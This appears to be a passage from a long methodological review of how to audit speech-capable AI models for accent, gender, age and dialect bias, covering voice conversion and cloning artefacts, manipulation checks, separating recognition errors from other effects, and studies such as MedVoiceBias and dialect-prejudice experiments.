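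The losses also differed by accent. With the audio-code system, accent recognition fell from 78% to 62% for English accents and from 88% to 21% for South Asian ones, but rose from 20% to 46% for American accents. Bakari's team explain that the system shifts speech towards American and Canadian accents, which reflects its training data. An auditor who used it to test English against South Asian speakers would be comparing a largely intact accent with one that was mostly lost. However, no listeners judged these recordings, and a classifier may also fail because processed audio is unfamiliar to it.

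Ordinary voice conversion can therefore test how a model responds to timbre and, if the pitch is right, to perceived gender. It does not by itself change the speaker's accent. If an auditor converts the man from Leeds into the voice of a woman from Lagos, the output should have her timbre and his Leeds accent.

Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues describe voice conversion as a way to alter both accent and perceived gender. In their user study, people who spoke English as a first language heard themselves converted into voices from one of six accent groups. Unless the system changed pronunciation too, they heard their own accents with someone else's timbre. This uncertainty does not affect the team's tests of the models, which used cloned voices. It is also hard to tell what a technique does from its name. *MimicLM* (2026) distinguishes traditional voice conversion from voice imitation, which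 copies speaking style as well as timbre, and mentions a newer version of Seed-VC that supports imitation better.

Voice conversion can still help in a test of accents if the auditor converts speakers with different accents to one voice, as Taveras and colleagues did.

### Traces of the source speaker

A converted voice seldom matches the target completely. Li, Wang and Gu (2025), in *USM-VC*, explain that the content representations contain some of the source speaker's timbre, which leaks into the output. Mehta, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SemAlignVC*, report the same problem in systems based on language models.

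One remedy is to simplify the content, for instance by replacing each representation with the closest of a few hundred standard ones. This filters out timbre, but Liu points out that it also removes details listeners need to make out the words. It can remove the accent too, as the third anonymisation system did. Seed-VC instead uses a separate program during training to first change the timbre of each recording, so that the decoder cannot learn to rely on whatever timbre remains in the content.

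Wellington and colleagues measured how much of the source recording leaks into the converted speech for pairs of British speakers. Their score rises as the converted speech's similarity to the source approaches its similarity to the target. The target was always a man from southern England, recorded in an office. The score was 1.1 when the source was another man of the same age group and accent, also recorded in an office. It was 3.0 for a Scottish man, 6.5 for a woman and 2.1 for a man recorded in a car. The car result suggests that background noise leaks through as well.

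Each score comes from a single pair of speakers, so the exact values mean little. In a second, cleaner set of recordings, the woman's score was only 1.2, still twice that of a matched man. Wellington and colleagues note that conversion between genders tends to cause more distortion. They could not tell whether the woman's high score came from distortion or from features of her delivery, such as melody. Either would complicate a gender test, because a model might respond to the distortion or the leftover features instead of the new voice.

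### Accent conversion and cloning from text

Accent conversion adds a step between the encoder and the decoder. *PHONOS* (2026) describes a system that encodes Indian-accented speech as a series of content units, translates them into the units an American speaker would produce, and decodes the result with the original speaker's embedding. Much of this research aims to remove foreign accents, but an auditor who wants to hear one person in several accents needs to add them. *Adaptive and High-Fidelity Matching Algorithm for Retrieval-Based Accent Conversion* (2026) tested both removing and adding accents, and found that the American speakers still sounded like themselves after conversion to other accents. Vevo, a system described in *Overview of the Amphion Toolkit (v0.2)* (2025), copies timbre from one sample and style from another, so an auditor could in principle vary the two independently.

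According to Yang and Hansen's *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (2026), cloning systems can copy both the timbre and the accent of a voice sample, but controlling the two separately is hard.

The strength of the accent may depend on a setting. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *MegaTTS 3*, describe a cloning system that makes three predictions at each step: *u* without the text or the sample, *t* with the text alone, and *s* with both. It combines them as

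output = u + a(t − u) + b(s − t),

where *a* is the weight on the text and *b* the weight on the speaker. The text alone implies an average pronunciation. As Jiang and colleagues increased *a*, the speech went from badly pronounced, to the speaker's own accent, to something close to the standard accent. The twelve voices that asked about renting came from this system, and Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues do not state the setting they used.

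The table compares what usually happens under each technique, though individual systems vary.

| | Voice conversion | Accent conversion | Cloning from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Words** | Kept from the source, with some damage | Kept from the source, with some damage | Taken from the script, with occasional misreadings |
| **Timbre** | The target's, with traces of the source's | Meant to remain the source's | Copied from the sample |
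| **Pitch** | The source's melody, sometimes moved to the target's range | The source's range, sometimes with a new melody | Generated afresh, roughly in the sample's range |
| **Pronunciation** | Mostly the source's | Changed to the new accent | Somewhere between the sample's accent and a standard one |
| **Pace** | The source's | The source's in some systems, changed in others | Generated afresh |
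| **Recording noise** | Partly carried over from the source | Partly carried over from the source | No source recording, but noise in the sample may affect the result |

### Recordings that nobody performed

Several tests that hold content constant across voices used voice cloning, including *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* and the test with twelve voices. Nobody spoke the sentences in these recordings.

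Unlike Baugh, a clone has no expectations that could affect its delivery. It can also read hundreds of questions in an accent that no available actor can imitate. Cloning uses no source recording, so no other speaker's timbre can carry over into the output.

The main drawback of generating speech instead of converting a recording is less control over delivery. Twelve voices converted from one recording of a question all pause in the same place and stress the same word, but if software generates the question separately in each voice, one may sound hurried and another hesitant. Even two clones of the same voice can differ, because generation is partly random. A model might then respond to differences in delivery, such as hesitation, even though the script is the same. An auditor can reduce this problem by generating each question several times in each voice.

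*Lost in Phonation* (Lameris, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues, 2025) combined voice cloning and voice conversion. It cloned speakers from two collections of recordings, then converted each synthetic recording into breathy and creaky versions. The delivery is therefore similar across versions of a recording, but not across speakers. *Hear Me Out* (Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely, 2025) kept the human performance instead of synthesizing one. Its tool lets users ask a speech model a question, repeat it in a converted voice, and compare the answers. The project page describes the differences in one gender example as "more subtle and inconsistent under repetition", so here too an auditor would need a baseline from repeated runs of the same input.

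Researchers disagree about whether synthetic speech distorts results. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) replaced its synthetic recordings with human ones and got very similar results, with a rank correlation above 0.9 for every model. But that test was about emotion, and a cloning system that reproduces sadness well could still reproduce a Glasgow accent badly. *VIBE* (2026) criticises fairness tests for relying on synthetic speech and uses human recordings instead. These have authentic accents, but the speakers' voices also differ in other ways, as in a verbal-guise test.

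### Forty Mandarin speakers and their clones

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, tested whether voice cloning works equally well for people with and without a strong regional accent. They took three recorded utterances from each of 40 people, 20 who spoke heavily accented Mandarin and 20 who spoke standard Mandarin. Half of the 40 were women. For each utterance, they gave three commercial systems, ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice, a transcript and about 20 seconds of other speech by the same person. This produced 360 clones, each with the same words as an original recording.

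The researchers first compared the clones with the originals using five speaker-embedding models. In all five, the clones of accented speakers were further from their originals than the clones of standard speakers were from theirs, and the difference was statistically significant in three. In ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used model, the average distance was 0.491 for accented speakers and 0.416 for standard ones.

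However, a person's own recordings also differ from one another. Yang and colleagues therefore subtracted the average distance between each speaker's originals:

clone divergence = (distance from originals to clones) − (distance between originals).

In ECAPA-TDNN, this left 0.074 for accented speakers and 0.079 for standard ones. The difference between the groups disappeared in all five models, so by this measure the software had copied both groups equally well.

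Listeners, however, rated clones of accented speakers as less similar to the original speaker than clones of standard speakers. Yang and colleagues had native Mandarin speakers rate the similarity from 1 to 5 in an online test. They kept 67 of the 138 people who completed it, excluding, among others, people who had not used headphones and people from the same broad dialect region as the accented speakers, who might have found the accents easier to follow. For AnyVoice, the odds of a higher rating were about 3.7 times as great for a standard speaker as for an accented one, and for MiniMax about 3.4 times. ElevenLabs showed no clear difference, but its clones of both groups got much lower ratings.

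The listeners also rated the clones as easier to understand than the originals, and the improvement was larger for accented speech. This pattern did not differ clearly between the three systems.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the systems had weakened the accents, which would make the clones clearer and less like the people they copied. This is plausible, but they did not ask anyone to rate the accents. The accented recordings also came from a collection of conversational speech, while the standard ones came from a collection made for training speech synthesis. Software that reads a transcript aloud will tend to tidy up casual conversation, whatever the accent, and that alone could make a clone clearer and less recognisable.

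Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, measured accents more directly. They recorded a man and a woman from Scotland and a man and a woman from Australia, and cloned them with two systems, F5-TTS and MaskGCT. A third system, SPARC, took each speaker's own recording apart and rebuilt it in the same speaker's voice. SPARC is a conversion system that works from the movements of articulation, so it should keep the accent. Listeners from the speaker's own region compared each result with a real recording of the same sentence. These were the average ratings for similarity of accent, from 1 to 5:

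| Speaker | F5-TTS clone | MaskGCT clone | SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish woman | 1.98 | 2.54 | 3.91 |
| Scottish man | 2.06 | 2.48 | 3.57 |
| Australian woman | 3.14 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Australian man | 2.81 | 3.16 | 3.10 |

The clones lost much more of the Scottish accents than SPARC did, but there was no such pattern for the Australians. With only two speakers per country, this could reflect the individuals rather than their accents. Listeners also found it hard to judge accent separately from voice, which weakens the ratings. SPARC damaged the Australian woman's timbre so badly that she scored only 1.14 for sounding like herself, and this may have lowered her accent rating too. When listeners marked each place where the accent sounded different, SPARC had the fewest marks for all four speakers.

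### What a weakened accent does to a bias test

Suppose a speech model gives useful answers 5 percentage points less often to people with a certain accent. If a clone keeps only 40% of the accent's strength and the gap is proportional to that strength, the test will show a gap of 2 points. An auditor would need about 2,900 pairs to detect the 2-point gap, as in the earlier example about renting, but only about 470 to detect the 5-point gap. An auditor with 500 pairs would probably report no significant difference, even though real callers with that accent get worse service.

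If cloning weakens an accent, the model's bias may not shrink in proportion. A model that reacts to even a slight foreign accent would treat the clone almost as it treats a real speaker, while one that reacts only to accents it can identify might not react to the clone at all. Accent-related recognition errors are the most likely effect to disappear, because clearer speech is easier to recognise. A test with cloned voices could therefore miss the most common kind of quality-of-service disparity but still detect some stereotyping.

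Voice conversion also distorts comparisons between accents when it weakens some more than others. If the software preserves Australian accents better than Scottish ones, a model equally biased against both will seem less biased against Scottish speakers.

Cloning does not always weaken an accent. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Accent Analogy Guidance*, worked on the opposite problem in dubbing, where a clone made to speak another language keeps the original speaker's accent. Processing can hide a gap by weakening accents, so a finding of no difference is only as reliable as the evidence that the accents were still present. It can also create a gap, as uneven distortion could have done in Taveras and colleagues' experiment, so a finding of a difference needs evidence that the recordings differed only in accent.

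### Checking the recordings

A manipulation check tests whether a recording changed in the intended way and in no other. A sound test of voices needs several.

| Check | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| Listeners identify the accent and rate its strength | An accent that the software has weakened or turned into a different one |
| Listeners identify the speaker's gender | An incomplete conversion, such as a woman's timbre at a man's pitch |
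| Listeners rate naturalness | Processing that makes one group sound more artificial |
| Word error rate | Words that the software has dropped, changed or blurred |
| Duration and pauses | A group whose voices speak faster or hesitate more |
| Loudness | Recordings that are harder to hear because they are quieter |
| Speaker similarity | Traces of the source speaker, or a poor copy of the target |

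Zhong and colleagues recruited listeners from each accent's own region because outsiders may not notice what is missing. An American, for example, might accept a voice as Scottish when a Scot would not. Software is not yet a good substitute for human listeners. In the same study, embedding distances from two speaker-recognition models tracked listeners' ratings of accent and voice poorly. Listeners in Yang and colleagues' study also heard a difference that five embedding models did not show after the researchers adjusted for each speaker's own variability.

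Word error rates for cloned voices should be compared with those for real speakers. Recognisers make more errors on many accents anyway, so a high rate for a cloned accent does not prove that the clone is faulty. A low rate may be more worrying, because if a recogniser makes many errors on real speakers from Glasgow but few on their clones, the clones have probably lost some of their accent. People should also transcribe some of the recordings to check whether the words are intelligible.

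Duration is easy to overlook, though it is easy to measure. In the user study by Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues, one participant thought the speed of speech had made the model react differently, and another thought it made a voice sound younger or more nervous. But an auditor who makes every recording equally long may remove part of the accent. Loudness is simpler to control because an auditor can set all the recordings to the same level, as Yang and colleagues did before their test.

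Acoustic measurements can show that voice conversion software worked, but not that anyone would notice the change. Lameris and colleagues confirmed that their breathy and creaky versions differed in the expected acoustic properties, and also checked whether the speech models could identify the speaker's gender. OpenAI's speech model labelled nearly every speaker male, and its answers showed no systematic variation with voice quality. Checking whether a model can identify an attribute helps to interpret a lack of variation, although a model that cannot name the attribute when asked might still give answers that vary with it.

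Finally, a check can fail because it is too small. Ten listeners may find no difference in naturalness between two groups of voices even when there is one large enough to affect a model. The auditor should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and recruit enough listeners to rule out a difference of that size.

### Converting to another voice of the same group

Even a converted recording that passes every check has been processed by software, unlike the original. Suppose a speech model gives useful answers to 85% of questions in men's original voices and 76% after those recordings are converted to women's voices. The 9-point drop might come from the change in gender or from the conversion itself.

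A same-group control separates the effect of conversion from any effect of gender. The auditor also converts the men's recordings into the voices of other men. If the model gives useful answers to 81% of those, conversion alone lowers the rate by 4 points, and only the remaining 5 points of the drop could be due to gender. Wellington and colleagues likewise converted between two men of the same age group and accent, and so learned how much leakage to expect when the speakers' groups did not differ.

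The remaining 5 points may still include the extra distortion from crossing between genders. To remove it, the auditor can start from women's recordings as well:

| Source | Converted to men's voices | Converted to women's voices | Women's voices minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 81% | 76% | −5 |
| Women | 78% | 79% | +1 |

Crossing between genders makes women's voices look worse in the first row and better in the second. Averaging the two rows cancels this effect and leaves a gap of 2 points against women's voices. Half the difference between the rows is the penalty for crossing, 3 points. The calculation assumes that the penalty is the same in both directions, and the checks on naturalness and word error rate can show whether that is reasonable.

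The control needs several target voices in each group. If the only targets are one man and one woman, a difference in the model's answers may come from that woman's particular voice, or from the software copying it badly, as SPARC did with the Australian woman. If the model's answers vary as much between two men's voices as between a man's and a woman's, the auditor has no evidence of a gender effect.

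The equivalent for cloned accents is to clone several speakers of each accent, including the standard one, so that every recording is synthetic. All the recordings then get the same amount of processing, but its effects may still differ, since a system trained mostly on American speech may reproduce American voices more faithfully. Where real recordings of the same speakers exist, the auditor can test those too. If the gap between accents is much larger for the real speakers than for their clones, the cloning has probably weakened the accents.

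## What it means to hold the content fixed

After checking the voices, an auditor must still decide what counts as the same content. Two recordings have the same script if their correct transcripts would be identical. They have the same recognised words if the model also identifies the same words in both. They carry the same message if each expresses the same question as a speaker of the group it represents would, which may take different words.

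Giving every voice the same sentences controls only the script. The model may recognize "Is the flat still free?" as "Is the flood still free?" in one accent, and so respond to a different question. This can create a gap between accents even if the model would treat both groups the same when it recognized their words correctly. A shared script can also hide a gap that real speakers would meet, because some of them would naturally say "That flat still free?" instead.

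### Recognition effects and other effects

The total effect of a voice is the difference it makes to the answers, whatever the reason. Write W(A) for the words the model recognises when voice A reads the script, and Y(A, w) for the chance of a useful answer when the model receives voice A and recognises the words w. Comparing voice A with voice B gives

total effect = Y(A, W(A)) − Y(B, W(B)).

Adding and subtracting Y(A, W(B)) divides this into two parts:

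recognition effect = Y(A, W(A)) − Y(A, W(B))

other effects = Y(A, W(B)) − Y(B, W(B)).

The recognition effect is the change in the model's output when voice A is kept but the words the model recognized from it are replaced with those it recognized from voice B. The other effects are the changes in output when the recognized words are kept and the voice is changed. These other effects are zero in a cascaded system because the language model never receives the voice.

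Suppose a model gives useful answers to 85% of questions asked in voice A and 77% of the same questions asked in voice B. Suppose also that it would give useful answers to 80% in voice A if it misheard voice A the way it mishears voice B. Then recognition errors account for 5 points of the 8-point gap, and something else accounts for the other 3.

Nobody can observe the 80% directly, because voice A does not produce voice B's errors. An auditor could approximate it by having voice A read out the words the model recognized from voice B, including "flood", though the model may misrecognize some of those. The split can also change if the auditor keeps voice B and swaps in the words from voice A, because errors may affect the model's output less in one voice than in the other.

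Current recognisers' error rates still differ enough between accents for this to matter. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the most accurate model on the recordings of Americans that Ginjala and colleagues used. In a second collection, its error rate was 5.8% for American accents, 7.8% for Indian accents and 8.0% for African accents.

Researchers commonly have each speech model transcribe the recordings as a precaution, as Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues did with their six accents. Similar error rates across accents make a large effect from misrecognized words less likely but do not rule one out. Word error rate counts a missing "not" the same as a missing "the", and a model may recognize words differently when answering a question than when transcribing it.

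### Clean text, transcripts and audio

An auditor can estimate the two parts by submitting each question in three forms: the script as clean text, the system's own transcript of each recording, and the recording itself. In the example, the results might look like this:

| Useful answers | Clean text | Transcript | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voice A** | 90% | 87% | 85% |
| **Voice B** | 90% | 82% | 77% |
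| **Gap in points** | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The gap between the two sets of transcripts estimates the recognition effect, and the additional 3 points of gap in the audio estimate the other effects. Both voices read the same script, so the clean text can't reveal a gap between them, but it provides a baseline. Both voices do worse than typed input, and voice B falls further below it.

The estimate assumes that an error does the same damage in a transcript as in speech. It may do more in a transcript. If a caller says "flat" and the transcript records "flood", a model reading the transcript has only the wrong word, while a speech model may retain enough of the sound to infer "flat" from the rest of the sentence.

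All three forms also have to go to the same language model. Billa (2026) showed how much this matters in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, which compared speech models with cascaded systems. He measured agreement between systems' answers on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On a test of common sense, the speech model Ultravox scored 0.65 against a cascade with a different language model, but 0.78 against one with Ultravox's own language model. Some of the apparent effect of hearing the question therefore came from the difference between the two language models.

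When Ultravox and its matching cascade both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time, and the transcript was correct in 81% of those cases. Other shared mistakes began with speech recognition errors. Both systems misrecognized "mountie" as "Amante", missed the clue that the question was about Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto.

When a model behaves so much like a cascade, other effects can change few of its answers, at least on questions whose answers depend only on the words. They could change more of Qwen2-Audio's answers, since it scored only 0.54 against its own cascade when judging whether a text was positive or negative. But Billa did not compare groups of speakers, so even Ultravox's few disagreements could be concentrated among certain voices.

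### Surgery recommendations in 36 voices

Tam and Chen (2025), in *MedVoiceBias*, used text, transcripts and audio to study medical decisions. They cloned 36 voice profiles to read 170 clinical cases as patients. Twelve profiles came from ordinary speakers, half in their twenties and half aged 60 or over, with equal numbers of men and women. The other 24 came from two men and two women who each spoke in six styles, such as sad, laughing or whispering. They generated three versions of every sentence and kept the one that the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed best.

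Six models then had to say whether each patient needed surgery. These are the percentages of cases in which they said yes when asked for a direct answer, leaving out the emotional recordings:

| Model | Clean text | Transcript | Audio | Younger voices | Older voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5 | 19.4 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6 | 21.2 | 31.8 | 25.3 | 17.9 |
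| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 97.6 | 14.8 | 75.3 | 85.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 11.2 | 5.3 | 20.6 | 16.8 | 14.9 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 53.9 | 26.5 | 88.8 | 87.6 | 90.1 |

Text and audio gave significantly different results in four of the six models. GPT-4o-mini recommended surgery in 45 of the 170 cases when they were presented as text, but in only 9 when they were presented as audio. Its result on transcripts of the audio was in between, so one could attribute 7 percentage points of the drop to transcription errors and 14 to something else about the audio.

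The same arithmetic makes no sense for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Replacing clean text with transcripts lowered its rate of recommending surgery by 83 points, and replacing transcripts with audio raised it by 60. The transcripts contained about six errors per hundred words, which could hardly have removed the grounds for surgery in most cases. The transcripts may also have differed from the clean text in layout or punctuation, and a model that recommends surgery to 97.6% of patients may not be basing its answer on their symptoms. Only GPT-4o-mini's transcript results fall between its clean-text and audio results, though Tam and Chen describe the transcript results as intermediate. The error rate they give is Whisper's, so the transcripts probably contain Whisper's errors and not those of the six models.

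A gap between text and audio is not yet a gap between groups of people. GPT-4o-mini recommended surgery far less often to patients who spoke than to patients who typed, but equally often to younger and older voices. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed much less between text and audio, yet recommended surgery to 25.3% of younger voices and 17.9% of older ones. In a comparison between two groups, the clean-text result cancels out:

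(audio for A − text) − (audio for B − text) = audio for A − audio for B.

The text–audio comparison may also involve fewer voices than the age comparison. Each of the six overall audio rates equals a whole number of cases out of 170, which suggests one answer per case. GPT-4o-mini's overall rate of 5.3% is higher than its rate for either age group, so it cannot be an average of the two.

The largest age gap was in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which recommended surgery for 85.3% of younger voices and 73.5% of older ones. Tam and Chen warn that such a gap could leave older patients undertreated. But the older voices also had a higher word error rate (8.9% vs. 6.1%) and longer recordings (42.4 vs. 34.0 seconds), and there were only six older speakers. The model may have responded to perceived age, missed some symptoms, processed long recordings poorly, or reacted to something else about those six people.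 Separate transcript results for younger and older voices would have helped test whether recognition errors contributed to the gap, but Tam and Chen give only a combined figure.

The results from the second set of instructions, which required the models to name the probable disease before deciding, make a fixed attitude to older patients less likely. Under these instructions, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery slightly more often to older voices (28.2%) than to younger ones (23.7%). Five of the six models still showed significant age differences, so the choice of voice affected the answers. Three models gave significantly different results for male and female voices when they answered directly, but none did when they named the disease first.

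### What a standard script leaves out

Scripted wording remains a problem even when recognition is correct. When an African American speaker reads a script in standard English, the recording captures at most the accent of African American English, and the speaker might not have chosen those words.

The combination is more unusual for some speakers than for others. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) points out that not all Black Americans use the dialect, and not everyone who uses it is Black. Many people speak standard English with a recognisably Black accent, as some of the student callers in Philadelphia did. A standard script read in such a voice fairly tests how a model treats these people, but not how it treats people who use dialect grammar, such as "She happy".

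Grammar may affect speech recognition more than accent does. Mojarad and Tang measured the two effects separately in five recognition systems. Utterances that left out "is" or "are" had error rates 9.7 to 13.6 points higher than utterances that included them. Pronouncing "test" as "tes'" made the word itself harder to recognise but raised the error rate of the whole utterance by about 3 points at most. The study compared different utterances from recorded interviews, not matched pairs, and most of the systems were several years old, so the effects may differ in size in current speech models.

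When the two features occurred together, their combined effect was roughly the sum of their separate effects. If that holds more widely, an auditor could test accent and grammar separately and add the results. But the estimate is imprecise, since the combined effect could have been up to 8 points smaller than the sum or up to 4 points larger.

Grammar can also cause errors when questions are typed and nothing can be misheard. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, typed questions to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. When they asked about a particular product with the verb included ("Is this jacket machine washable?"), Rufus answered incorrectly 6% of the time (6 of 108 questions). When they left the verb out ("This jacket machine washable?"), it failed 69% of the time (25 of 36), searching for other products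 instead of answering. A voice test that used only the first version would have missed this failure, however many African American voices it included.

Harvey and colleagues produced the dialect versions with software that applies grammatical rules compiled by linguists. They caution that their results are evidence of bias against text written in the dialect, which is a narrower claim than bias against Black people. The same caution applies to results obtained with cloned voices.

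### Text experiments on dialect

The best-known experiments on dialect adapted the matched-guise test to writing. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". They inserted each version into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be", with no mention of race, and measured how likely the model was to continue with words like "intelligent" or "lazy".

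The study tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models associated the dialect with negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, they chose to convict in 68.7% of cases with the dialect version and 62.1% with the standard one. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with the dialect version and 22.8% with the standard one.

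When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its strongest associations were all positive, but its associations with the dialect were all negative. They suggest that developers had trained models not to express open racism but had done nothing about prejudice triggered by dialect. If a model recognises a Black voice reading standard English, it might respond as cautiously as if someone had mentioned race, or as negatively as it does to the dialect. If it responds cautiously, a voice test would make the model look fair despite its prejudice against the dialect.

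Harvey and colleagues question whether the pairs in this experiment have the same content. The translators were told to expand abbreviations, correct punctuation and remove emoticons, which makes a text more formal as well as more standard. They also removed swear words, despite being told not to. In over 10% of pairs, the original contained more swearing than its translation. A model that rates the original's writer as ruder may therefore be reacting to the swearing.

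This criticism weakens the comparison of whole tweets more than it weakens the results for single features. Hofmann and colleagues found that each of the eight features they examined, including leaving out "is" or "are", evoked the stereotypes on its own. They also tested texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the pattern.

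Later researchers have tried to make cleaner pairs. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) describes 35 purpose-written pairs of short texts, 15 of them introductions and 20 messages. Both versions in a pair have the same factual content, and the dialect features come from a documented list. Nineteen models produced 144,402 responses, but the main statistical tests counted pairs rather than responses. That is the right choice, because asking about one pair thousands of times reveals nothing about how a model would treat a different pair.

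*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests only examples that annotators found natural and that gave stable results. All six models it examined tended to continue a text in standard English even when all the preceding text was in African American English. The strongest trigger for this switch was negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", a grammatical feature that a standard English script never contains.

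How a test presents the texts also matters. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the tweets in the same 2,019 pairs on twelve traits, from 1 to 5. The models rated each tweet separately in one condition and both versions together in the other. They measured bias with Cohen's *d*, the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

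Even when the models rated the tweets separately, they rated the standard versions better on almost every trait. For how articulate a tweet was, *d* was between 0.59 and 0.69. When the models compared the versions side by side, the gaps mostly grew, and DeepSeek-V3's average *d* rose by about half. The increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama, the family of one of the three models. Because these are the same tweets, some of the gap again reflects differences in formality and swearing, which a direct comparison would also make more obvious.

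A typical voice test resembles the condition with separate ratings, since each recording gets its own session. This design suits an assistant that answers one caller at a time, but it may underestimate the bias of a system that ranks recorded job interviews against one another. Names seem to work differently, because the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested gave applications equal rank when only the name differed.

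Kondapally and colleagues also disagree with Hofmann and colleagues about the effect of naming a group openly. When Kondapally's team told the models which dialect each tweet was in, the side-by-side bias increased in two of the three models. Both results may be right, since Kondapally's team named the dialect of a tweet and Hofmann's team asked about African Americans in general. But an auditor cannot assume that a recognisable voice will make a model more careful.

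Matching the message also makes a test less realistic. People who speak different dialects often talk about different things, and Hofmann and colleagues point out that a system screening job applicants' social media posts would never receive translated pairs. They therefore repeated their experiments with unpaired tweets by different people, which are more realistic but less controlled, and got broadly consistent results. Few voice tests include a similar unpaired comparison, because they give every speaker the same questions.

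Hofmann and colleagues note that their method could extend to speech models, and an experiment they cite with human listeners suggests how. A Black speaker gave an alibi in African American English and in standard English, and listeners judged the speaker more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy in the dialect version. The difference came from the wording, which a test that changes only the voice would have held fixed.

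### Useless answers and biased answers

The terms quality-of-service disparity (more useless answers for one group) and content-level bias (coherent answers that say different things) describe what is wrong with the answers, not how it came about. Either problem can arise with or without misrecognition:

| | The model mishears the words | The model gets the words right |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality-of-service disparity** | It hears "flood" for "flat" and explains how to report a leak | It gives one caller a full answer and another two vague lines |
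| **Content-level bias** | It hears an income of "fifteen thousand" for "fifty thousand" and suggests cheaper areas | It suggests cheaper areas because of the caller's accent |

Rufus's failure was a quality-of-service problem, while the convictions in Hofmann and colleagues' hypothetical trials were content-level bias. A difference in surgery recommendations is also a difference in content, though a misheard symptom could cause it.

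Some answers belong in both rows. In the user study by Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues, one answer asked a user to repeat the question in English. The answer was useless, and several participants also found it rude or insulting. One of them said the caller had been perfectly clear.

Software can detect much of a quality-of-service disparity. The same researchers measured each answer's word count and its similarity in meaning to the question. They counted an answer as low quality if its similarity score was in the bottom quarter for that model. If a caller asked about a vacant flat, an answer about leaks would score badly, but a polite, detailed answer that steered the caller to a worse neighbourhood would score well.

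The transcripts are most useful for diagnosing a quality-of-service disparity. If they produce the same gap between groups as the audio, the developer should start by improving recognition. If they produce no gap, better recognition is unlikely to help.

To detect content-level bias that does not come from mishearing, the auditor can compare audio answers on questions that the model transcribed correctly in both voices. The auditor can then compare both with the model's answer to the clean text to see which group got the unusual advice. However, dropping the misheard questions leaves an easier set, and question difficulty can change the size of a gap or even reverse it.

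None of these comparisons shows what happens when people use their own dialect. For that, the auditor needs a second script and has to combine it with the voices:

| | Standard wording | Dialect wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Text** | Reference | Effect of wording without a voice |
| **Voice from another group** | Reference for the voices | Wording in an unexpected voice |
| **Voice from the dialect's own group** | Effect of voice alone | The speaker's voice and wording together |

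The usual voice test compares only the two voices reading standard wording. A real dialect speaker's treatment is closer to that of the dialect voice reading dialect wording. Comparing that condition with the standard voice reading standard wording gives the combined effect of voice and wording. If this effect is much larger than the sum of the two separate effects, the model is reacting to the combination.

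Speakers of the dialect should write the second script, because software may apply too many rules or too few. The tool that Harvey and colleagues used often left questions unchanged when converting them to Chicano English, and it made so many changes in some Appalachian versions that the researchers discarded them. Even native speakers need clear instructions about the situation. Mojarad and Tang cite research in which African Americans reported changing their speech so that a recogniser would understand them. Someone who says "That flat still free?" to a friend may say "Is the flat still free?" to a machine.

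## Accent results and the number of speakers behind them

The test in which twelve voices asked about renting used a standard script throughout. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues published the results in two papers, in March and April 2026. Some of their methods showed differences between accents and others did not. The results for each accent come from the voices of only two people.

### Forty questions in twelve voices

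In March, for the larger study, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used five questions for each of eight situations, such as asking for a pay rise, reporting a safety problem, requesting a refund and renting a flat. The six accents were Chinese, Eastern European, Indian, Latin American, mainstream American and southern British. For each accent, the researchers picked one man and one woman at random from EdAcc, a collection of conversations in many accents of English, and cloned their voices with MegaTTS3. Each clone read all 40 questions twice, once fluently and once with hesitations. LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni each answered all 960 recordings, for a total of 2,880 answers, or 240 per voice.

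Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the answers. It received each question and answer as text, with no information about the speaker. The researchers then repeated part of the comparison with people.

| Method | Material | Result for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge rates each answer from 1 to 5 | 2,880 answers | No overall effect of accent (p = 0.33) |
| Judge picks the better of two answers | 1,350 pairs | Eastern European speech won 142 and lost 192 (p = 0.007) |
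| Judge picks the best and worst of six answers | 238 sets | No accent differed significantly from American |
| People pick the best and worst of four answers | 420 sets | Eastern European (p < 0.001) and Chinese (p = 0.004) ranked below American |

Accent explained about 0.2% of the variation in helpfulness ratings. It also had no detectable effect on ratings of formality, respectfulness or how competent the answer assumed the user to be. But this test pooled all the answers for each accent and ignored that every voice had asked the same questions, which makes small differences harder to detect. Many answers also scored exactly 3, so the scale left little room for them to differ.

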